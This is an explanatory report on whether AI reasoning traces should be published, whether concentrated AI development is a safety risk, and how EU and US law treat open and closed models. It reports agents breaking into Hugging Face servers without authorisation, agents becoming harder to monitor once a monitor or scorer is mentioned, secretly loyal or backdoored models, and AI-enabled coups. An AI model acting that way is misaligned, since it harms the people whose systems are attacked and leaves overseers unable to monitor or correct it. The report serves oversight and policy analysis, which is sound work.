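Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety risk, because a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This risk is real if the copier publishes the weights or does little testing, but smaller if the copier adds good safeguards of its own. The argument is also in line with Anthropic's commercial interest. It applies mainly to the newest models, because rivals can learn little from a closed model's traces once open-weight models reason about as well.

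### Private data in traces

An agent's trace can contain personal information that its answer does not. For example, a doctor who shared a trace from the thyroid experiments, rather than only the diagnosis, might reveal the patient's whole record.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's reasoning can contain private information. On several of its newest models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, partly so that a shared or leaked transcript doesn't expose the reasoning's contents. Anthropic gives no figure for how often private details appear in the reasoning. A developer could estimate the rate fairly easily by giving an agent invented records with distinctive names and numbers, then counting how many turn up in the trace but not in the answer.

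The privacy risk depends on who reads the trace. Someone who asks an agent to sort their own email can already read that email, so the trace exposes almost nothing new. If a shop's agent has looked at other people's orders, its trace might reveal them to a customer. Publishing traces to the world carries the most risk. Software can remove names and account numbers, but it will miss some. If 10,000 traces contain five personal details each and the software catches 99% of them, 500 details still become public.

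Encryption creates its own, smaller privacy problem. People who share a transcript can't see what information about them the encrypted part contains, so they have to trust the company's check to protect that information.

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish real customers' reasoning traces in bulk. It is a weak reason to withhold a trace from the person whose data it contains, and it doesn't apply to traces from tests on invented data.

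### Transcripts as training data

A published transcript might also teach a later model how agents get caught, because developers train new models on text from the web. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

First, published material has to end up in training data. It clearly can, since GLM-5.3 reproduced open-source code from memory. Recorded runs are even more likely to be included than other text, because developers seek them out to train agents.

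Next, the later model has to learn about monitoring from the transcripts, which is the weakest step in the argument. A model that reads many traces in which agents write "Let's hack" might learn to hide such thoughts, or it might learn that agents normally write them down. The experiments on Astra and the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Finally, what the model learns has to make it harder to monitor. Some evidence for this comes from prompts, but none comes from training. Merely mentioning a monitor made Astra's attacks on a decoy server harder to catch from its trace, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face expressed concern about a scorer after reading a paper about their test. Papers, system cards and news reports contain many descriptions of monitors and tests, so withholding only raw transcripts would probably achieve little.

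Developers can reduce the risk by clearly marking published transcripts so that others can leave them out of training data. This works only if everyone cooperates, and developers who want agent records for training have a reason not to. For now, this argument supports being careful with transcripts that show a monitor being fooled, but not refusing to publish raw reasoning in general.

### Who would use published traces

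One argument for publishing raw reasoning is that people could use it to contest decisions. Suppose a bank's agent turns down a bakery's loan application, and its trace shows that it took last year's income from the wrong column. The owner could point out the error without knowing whether the trace is faithful, whereas a summary might contain only "assessed the applicant's finances". The trace would be much less useful if the agent had marked down the application because of the owner's sex, since a trace may well leave that out.

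In this example, the developer's customer is the bank. Even if the developer gave the bank all the raw traces, the baker would see them only if the bank passed them on. Giving reasoning to the people affected is therefore a separate policy from publishing it to customers, and it requires the bank's cooperation or a law.

Researchers have a more straightforward use for raw traces, which is to test the summaries. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the original. The Social Science Research Council post objected in 2025 that outsiders had few ways to check such claims, and the companies' current rules still keep the originals from them. The test itself would be simple:

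1. Add a hint to several thousand questions and keep the cases in which it changed the answer.
2. Count how many of the raw traces mention the hint.
3. Count how many of the summaries mention it.

The gap could be large, since Young found far fewer acknowledgements in final answers than in traces, and a summary presumably falls between the two. Outsiders can run a version of this test on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models with their own summariser, but they wouldn't learn from it how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's summariser works.

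A closed developer could let outsiders check its summaries by publishing a few thousand of them alongside the raw traces, all from invented tasks. These would contain no customer data and be far too few to copy the model from. An outsider should choose the tasks, because otherwise the developer could pick ones where its summaries are accurate.

The strongest argument for publication is that it would help outsiders check safety claims. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting that Astra's traces have become harder to monitor, but the public has to rely on OpenAI and the few evaluators it admits, and would have to rely on them again for any later claim that the problem is fixed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes trace monitoring among 20 possible ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Most of these use technology that companies already run, but Ansari finds that they are ready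 only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Publication would reduce that dependence without ending it, since the developer could still leave out inconvenient traces, and outsiders would rarely have a separate record, like the agents' message board, to check them against.

### Arrangements short of full publication

The Social Science Research Council post proposes that businesses using AI for critical work get full traces, that researchers get enough data to test their methods, and that regulators be able to audit decisions in high-risk systems. The table below compares this kind of vetted access with three other compromises.

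| Arrangement | Who can read | Who can verify | Which risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Customers, for their own runs | Only the developer, which has the originals | The summary may omit or invent something |
| Access for vetted researchers | People the developer or a regulator admits | The same people, if they can choose which runs to examine | The developer may prefer friendly readers or withdraw access |
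| Delayed release | Anyone, after some months | Anyone, if the developer committed itself to the text in advance | The traces arrive too late to stop a harm, and may contain private data |
| Redacted transcripts of incidents | Anyone | Outsiders can check the reasoning they see, but not what is missing | The developer may remove what embarrasses it |

Publishing raw reasoning after a delay deserves more attention than it gets. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a year-old trace would probably give rivals little that they couldn't get from an open model, which removes most of the commercial objection. Old traces wouldn't help a baker who needs a loan now, but they would still be useful for much research that doesn't require the newest model.

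The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of each trace soon after the run, so that readers could later check that the trace had not been edited since. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and even a small edit would change it. A complete list of fingerprints would also let readers see if any traces were missing, though they would have no proof that the list itself was complete. Removing a customer's name would change the code too, so the developer would have to fingerprint each passage separately and withhold the private ones.

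Vetted access is better for current models and for incidents, where speed matters and the records are sensitive. Its weakness is that the developer usually does the vetting. To prevent the developer from selecting the readers or the evidence, a regulator or an independent body could choose the researchers, who could then draw a random sample of runs.

On balance, the arguments for secrecy justify withholding the newest closed models' raw traces from the public for a while, mainly because of distillation, and keeping customers' private data out of anything published. They don't justify letting only the developer ever compare summaries with the raw traces. A reasonable policy for a closed developer would be to publish samples of raw traces paired with their summaries when it releases a model, give access to researchers it didn't choose, and release traces from tests after a year. Most of this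 would place little burden on the developer, apart from the risk that someone finds something embarrassing.

### Traces from open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withhold its reasoning, because whoever runs the model sees the trace. OpenAI accepted this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that host the model to return the raw trace through the API unless the customer asks them not to. The guide notes that OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer this.

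People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company still see only what the host returns. But unlike customers of a closed model, they can switch to another host, run the model themselves, and check whether the trace they receive looks like the ones the model produces.

Open weights also change which arguments matter. Keeping traces secret can't protect the developer from distillation, because anyone can generate as many as they like. Private data stays with whoever runs the model, which is an advantage for a hospital with its own machines. Developers still face pressure to make traces look acceptable, and it may be stronger than for closed models. They can't filter what every reader sees, so they would have to train the model itself to write presentable traces. Open-weight developers therefore have particular reason to say whether they reward or penalise the content of their models'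 reasoning, since reading a trace doesn't show users how training shaped it.

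## Whether concentrated AI development is a safety problem

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. No customer could use it, and METR's researchers couldn't run it even while investigating the attack. Some people think leaving the most capable AI to a few companies is dangerous in itself, partly because of cases like this. Others think this is safer than having many companies build it.

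### Market share, capability and power

People use "concentration" to mean at least three things. Market share is concentrated when a few companies have most of the customers, or most of an input such as chips. Capability is concentrated when a few organisations have much better systems than anyone else. Power is concentrated when a few people can make major decisions that others can't check or reverse.

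These often go together, but one can exist without another. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But Meta was still spending heavily to catch up with the leading models. OpenAI's research model was good enough at hacking to break into another company, but it had no customers.

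Capability and power were also separate in the summer of 2026, when the US government forced two of Anthropic's best models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had the capability, but the government had the power to stop people from using it. Whether the government's power was concentrated in this sense depends on whether a court or Congress could have reversed the order.

The distinction affects which remedy to choose. If five companies resold the same model, each might have a modest market share, but one developer would still control the model.

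### One fault in many agents

The simplest argument against concentration concerns shared dependence:

1. Many agents run on the same few models, as most of those in the 2025 AI Agent Index do.
2. Copies of a model have the same faults.
3. Something that makes one copy fail will therefore tend to make the others fail too.
4. Organisations that would otherwise have failed at different times fail together.

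Suppose a model used in hospitals has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables it. If ten hospitals use ten unrelated models, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If they all use one model, the chance is 1%. In both cases, the average is one hospital failure every ten years. Sharing a model is worse only if ten failures at once do more harm than ten separate ones. That is likely for hospitals, because patients couldn't go to another hospital, but less likely for ten shops that use an agent to answer emails.

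Concentration also has safety advantages. A widely used model gets more testing, and a company running it on its own servers can repair it for everyone on the same day, once somebody notices the fault. Openness does not remove the risk of many users sharing the same fault. The Heartbleed bug affected a large share of the web because so many sites relied on OpenSSL, which was open-source. A popular open-weight model could fail in the same way, and repairs would reach its users more slowly.

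Having more developers may not prevent models from sharing the same failures if those developers train on similar text or on one another's outputs. The argument against concentration supports using models that fail in different ways, and it is hard to judge whether they do from the number of companies selling them.

### Seizing power with AI labour

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more alarming argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In outline:

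1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has needed many people to help, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, and this has been an important check.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work.
4. AI systems may obey whoever controls their training and instructions.
5. A small group with exclusive control of such systems could therefore seize power without much human support.

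The group might be a head of state and a few allies, military commanders, or executives at an AI company. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and about systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally until they have a chance to help whoever planted the loyalty. Goldwasser and colleagues' work on undetectable backdoors suggests that testing might not reveal a secret loyalty, although their proofs concern much simpler systems.

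Today's AI can't replace an army, so the third premise is about the future. One objection to the fourth premise is that AI might refuse orders more reliably than people do. A developer can train every copy of a model to reject unlawful orders, whereas a general can usually find some soldiers who will obey. But whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals, which takes minutes with many open-weight models. During the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined in and one refused, although many had written that the attack was unauthorised. Nobody had ordered them to attack, so this is only indirect evidence about orders, but it is a reason not to count on refusals.

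If several organisations had comparable AI and one attempted a coup, the others could help resist it. This is probably the best reason to want more than one developer, although more groups would then have the means to attempt a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems, setting rules against using AI for coups, and auditing systems for secret loyalties. A single company could adopt most of these measures, for example by preventing any executive from training a model without other staff knowing.

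Entrenching power may be easier than seizing it. A government that already controls the police could use AI to read its critics' messages without needing robot soldiers or exclusive access to the best model. Having many developers would give little protection if even one of them would sell to that government.

### Systems that only the developer sees

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that can do their work is very valuable to its developer. It could also help build the next system and put the company further ahead. The company might then sell less of its best AI to keep it from rivals, so its market share could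 fall as its lead in capability grew.

This leads to an argument about trust:

1. The most capable systems spend some or all of their working lives inside the company.
2. Outsiders can't observe them there.
3. They therefore depend on the company's reports.
4. The company has commercial reasons to leave things out.
5. So outsiders can't reliably tell how safe the systems are or what the company is using them for.

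*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often fix problems once the public notices them, and that internal use of AI systems lacks this pressure. Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A company might automate its research with an AI system that covertly pursues its own goals, or power could accumulate inside the company without outsiders detecting it.

A company could reply that secrecy doesn't prove carelessness. Stix and colleagues acknowledge there is no public evidence on whether companies examine internal systems less carefully. Companies also disclose problems voluntarily, as OpenAI did with Astra's traces. But the attack in July became public because Hugging Face found intruders on its own servers. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them.

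Fifty companies could be just as secretive as five, but concentration makes secrecy worse, mainly because fewer outsiders have a comparable system against which to check a developer's claims. Stix and colleagues propose dealing with secrecy directly, in ways that don't require more developers. Companies would set rules on who may use an internal system, create a board to oversee its use, and give government agencies a report on its abilities and safety tests before staff start using it.

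### Companies that define the danger

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. AI may be prone to capture because officials need expert advice and test results, and the leading developers have a lot of both. These companies gain from some rules and lose from others. Officials with nobody else to ask can't easily tell when the advice is self-serving, so the rules may come to suit the companies that gave it.

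A rule can favour large companies even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose a required safety test costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of the annual computing budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, but half that of a startup that spends $10 million. Exempting small models would help, but then companies would lobby over what counts as small.

Leading developers already help define what counts as safe. OpenAI used its own risk framework to decide that gpt-oss was safe to release. Two of the three measures that Amodei proposed in July 2026 would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

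The measures may still be right, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. Small companies lobby too, and they joined much larger ones in signing the July letter in favour of open weights. Governments can reduce their dependence on developers by employing their own experts, as Britain does at AISI, but AISI still needs developers to give it access. With only a few developers at the frontier, losing the cooperation of even one would leave a large gap in what a regulator knows.

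### Inspection and racing

One argument for having few developers is that they are easier to inspect. Three researchers spent six days and about $400,000 of computing investigating one incident at one company, and important questions remained unanswered. A government might be able to place inspectors in five companies, but probably not in fifty. A small group of companies can also agree on a safety standard more easily. But they could just as easily agree on what to hide from inspectors, so the advantage depends on inspectors having legal powers or another source of information.

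Competition might also make developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team is happy for a rival to succeed, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

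In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / μ = 1 / n, or s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More teams make things worse because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the team whose shortcut causes the disaster.

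More teams also increase the risk when every team knows the others' capabilities. If each team knows only its own, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the formula gives a risk of about 56% for two teams and 72% for five. When capability matters much more than cutting corners, at μ = 6, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

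These figures illustrate how incentives work and don't estimate any real risk. In the model, a team with no rivals always chooses complete safety, because the model leaves out other motives for neglecting it, such as saving money or impressing investors. The model also counts a working AI as a success whoever controls it, so it can't be used to compare the danger of racing with the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which the AI works perfectly for someone who wants to seize power.

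Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams in their model often take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The model doesn't include inspectors who check safety, so this finding doesn't show whether openness to inspection would also increase risk-taking.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can be dangerous even if none of them wants to win. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider cases where several people care only about the common good and each can do something that affects everyone. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few would do little harm.

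If N developers each have an independent chance p of wrongly deciding that a dangerous release is safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% for five developers and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% for fifty. One mistaken release is enough to make an open-weight model permanently available, because nobody can recall it.

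The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent, such as a pause in training. If each developer has a 95% chance of agreeing, five developers will all agree 77% of the time, but fifty will all agree 8% of the time. But a lone developer is more likely to withhold something useful. If each developer wrongly rejects a beneficial release 5% of the time, five developers deciding independently would all reject it about once in three million times.

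The figures of 23% and 92% depend on the errors being independent, which is doubtful because AI developers read the same research, use many of the same tests and hire one another's staff. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a flaw in a shared test misleads everyone, and that each developer's own mistakes bring its total error rate to 5%. The chance of at least one wrong release is then about 9% with five developers and 43% with fifty. If the developers always made the same mistakes, it would be 5% however many there were. But shared errors also make rivals less useful as a check, since a rival that has made the same mistake won't point it out.

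Developers who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. A developer has reason to reconsider a release if four others could have released something similar and chose not to. Under further assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that four decision-makers should each act only if they estimate the benefit to be larger than one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. More practically, they suggest deferring to existing institutions, such as laws. Doing so would let a country keep many developers while deciding collectively on the most dangerous releases.

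History gives less reason to worry about unilateral action than the arithmetic does. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede in the published version of *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that the historical record does not clearly support their advice, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out. People who act against the majority have often been right. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but a weaker one when a release is irreversible and could cause a pandemic, because even a long record of useful dissent wouldn't make up for one such mistake.

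The comparison with a single developer also depends on keeping p fixed. One developer with a 5% error rate is safer than five, but rivals, outside researchers and customers find mistakes, and a developer with no one to check it may make more of them. If its error rate rose above 23%, it would be more dangerous than the five independent developers together. It may also face the same kind of decision many times, and even at 5%, ten independent decisions would give it a 40% chance of at least one error. Nobody has measured these rates, so the arithmetic alone can't show how many developers would be safest. It also assumes good intentions, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a developer that wants power.

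### Who holds the computing power

In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute the idea that open release disperses power. They argue that building and using AI on a large scale takes computing power, data, skilled labour and ways to reach customers, all of which a few large companies control. Publishing a model's weights doesn't transfer any of these. It can even help the large companies, which may benefit from outsiders' unpaid work or use the language of openness to argue for favourable rules.

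Recent figures support the part of this argument about computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

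Owning chips is different from using them to develop frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and Google and Meta use many of their own for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five leading developers used for research, training and running their models. The unit is the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

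| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were in operation. If chips take six months to install instead of three, fewer were running and the share rises to about half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other uses, so developers outside the top five still had access to a lot of computing power.

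AI computing power may become more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and increase theirs a third faster than the world as a whole. Their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. The illustration extrapolates from a short period of very fast growth, which rising costs could end long before then. The two companies would also still depend on renting data centres from others, including rivals. Anthropic rents from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first large data centre.

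### What open weights still change

Widder and colleagues are right that downloading a model doesn't make its user a rival to OpenAI. A small company can adapt Kimi K3, but it couldn't train the next version and would probably have to rent computers to run this one. If it rented them from Amazon or Microsoft, it would depend on a cloud company instead of a model developer.

An open model is still an improvement for users, who can change hosts and keep the same model. Being able to leave also helps those who stay, because a company that raises its prices too far can lose them. People can also modify an open model for a language or task that doesn't interest its developer.

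Open weights spread the ability to use and adapt AI much more than the ability to build it. They reduce a developer's power over its customers, but they don't let outsiders see the systems it keeps for itself. Proposals for public or joint development are meant to spread control over building the models as well.

Open weights would help people resist a small group trying to seize power only if the best open model were close enough in capability to the group's own. The usual estimates, that open models lag closed ones by several months, cover only closed models that outsiders can test. An unreleased system could be further ahead, and only its developer would know by how much.

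## What the law asks of open and closed developers

OpenAI chose to report that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of tests. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to take some similar steps. These laws treat open and closed models more alike than public debate over open weights might suggest, and they contain very little about reasoning traces.

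### The European exemption for open models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on anyone who develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU, even if the developer is based elsewhere and charges nothing. Uploading a model's weights to a public website counts as offering it. The developer must write technical documentation that regulators can ask for, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

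The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts developers of open-source models from both kinds of documentation. They also don't need a representative in the EU. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as open only if anyone is free to obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or makes companies with many users ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does. The developer may ask for credit and may forbid some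 dangerous uses, within reason.

The developer also can't charge for access to the model. It loses the exemption if businesses have to pay while academics don't, or if people can use the model only on the developer's own website, which shows ads. It may still sell optional support or a premium version. The EU is stricter than the Open Source Initiative about how developers make money from a model, but much less strict about disclosure, since it doesn't require training code or a detailed description of the data.

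Open harnesses get a broader exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't apply to free and open-source AI systems unless they have a high-risk use or fall under its bans or transparency rules. A student who publishes a harness like Ark faces little legal risk under the Act.

### One open model below and above the line

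The exemption for models does not cover those that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. According to *Recital 104*, an open licence is not enough to exempt such a model.

Suppose a startup in Boston trains an open-weight model called Heron, with 50 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six:

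6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Heron is below the threshold, so the exemption applies. The startup then trains Heron to work as a coding agent, which takes another 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission treats this as further development of the same model, so the total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the startup loses the exemption.

The rules for counting training compute matter a good deal for agents. If Heron attempts each practice task ten times and the startup trains it only on the best attempt, the compute for all ten attempts counts, unless the data is public. But if Heron learns by imitating a larger model, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first. Estimates only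 have to be accurate to within 30%, so two honest developers with identical models could also end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

The startup has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which may be before training ends. It can argue that Heron isn't among the most capable models. This might well succeed, since the standard rises as models improve and GPT-4 had probably passed that threshold by 2023. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the full duties apply, and the startup can't avoid them by arguing that Heron's safeguards remove the risk.

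| Duty | Heron below the line | Heron above the line | Can the startup still do it once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes | It can keep testing, but can change only new versions |
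| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes | Only the incidents it hears about |
| Protecting the model from theft and attack | No | Yes | Only for versions it hasn't released |

The startup can still meet its documentation duties fairly well after it releases Heron. The duties that would matter most if Heron turned out to be dangerous are harder to meet by then, so the startup has to do most of that work before it publishes anything.

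The law leaves a bigger gap for modified copies. Someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Heron is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes, so the person who does it has none of these duties. The Commission set this threshold because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of very large changes, which suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of small ones. On this reading, the startup ought to test Heron without its refusals before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

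### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce a risk or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict access to a model. A recall could remove an open-weight model from the main download sites, but not from the computers of people who already have a copy.

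The Commission has started gently. Its AI Office, which supervises these rules, prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

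On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that companies do report incidents but the Commission has learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans for formal proceedings against both companies, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

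Any such case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before they reach the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies here. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

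That reading is broad, since placing a product on the market does not usually mean breaking into someone's servers. The Commission has a better argument for a model that the company also sells. In its guidelines, it treats the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and expects the developer to manage systemic risks from then on. If the Commission loses the argument over unreleased models, developers could keep their most capable systems outside the Act by never offering them to anyone. The guidelines would still cover internal use that is essential to a service for other people.

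### Traces in the European rules

The AI Act doesn't mention reasoning traces, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. It asks developers of systemic-risk models to give independent evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable versions, where these exist. An open-weight developer gives evaluators this access automatically. The code also lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among emerging safety measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

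The code doesn't give customers or the public a right to read traces. It also doesn't require developers to keep traces legible as their models change, so a company could give evaluators full access to traces that reveal less each year.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which don't apply yet, are more relevant to the baker whose loan application a bank's agent turned down. A system that judges people's creditworthiness will have to record events automatically, and the bank will have to keep the logs for at least six months. If the baker was borrowing in her own name, she could also ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision. The bank would write that explanation for her, and it may leave out what the trace would have shown.

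### California, New York and Illinois

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, so Heron falls well outside its scope.

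Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). These reports include risks from models the company uses only internally, which the European rules may not cover. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

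New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, with much the same thresholds, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. Under California's law, the public mostly has the developer's own account of whether it follows its framework, which an auditor could check against the company's records. How much audits help in checking a model's reasoning will depend on whether auditors can read the raw traces or only the company's descriptions of them.

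California's law has no exemption for open weights. Deploying a model includes letting other people copy or modify it, so publishing weights triggers the same report as launching a closed model. The law does make some allowance for openness. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights but not released ones, and a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information people can already find elsewhere, which is a narrow version of marginal risk. A developer can meet the publication duties whatever happens to the weights, but it can't report an incident it never hears about because it happened on someone's private computer.

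SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep or publish traces. It does treat a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a critical incident, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Traces are an obvious place to look for such deception, but the law doesn't require anyone to check them.

California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If OpenAI's framework included its promise not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", and specified the limit, the state could enforce that promise. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

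These laws may not last in their present form. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws, none of which has yet become a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what these three laws cover. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her party won both houses of Congress that month, so her version now has better prospects.

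### Federal support for open weights

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights, and proposed giving startups and academics better access to computing power.

The administration kept to this approach when it began testing models. An executive order of June 2026 allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials showed companies a framework for the tests. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, says the framework is voluntary, covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and exempts American open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. The framework was still unpublished in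 mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covers, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out.

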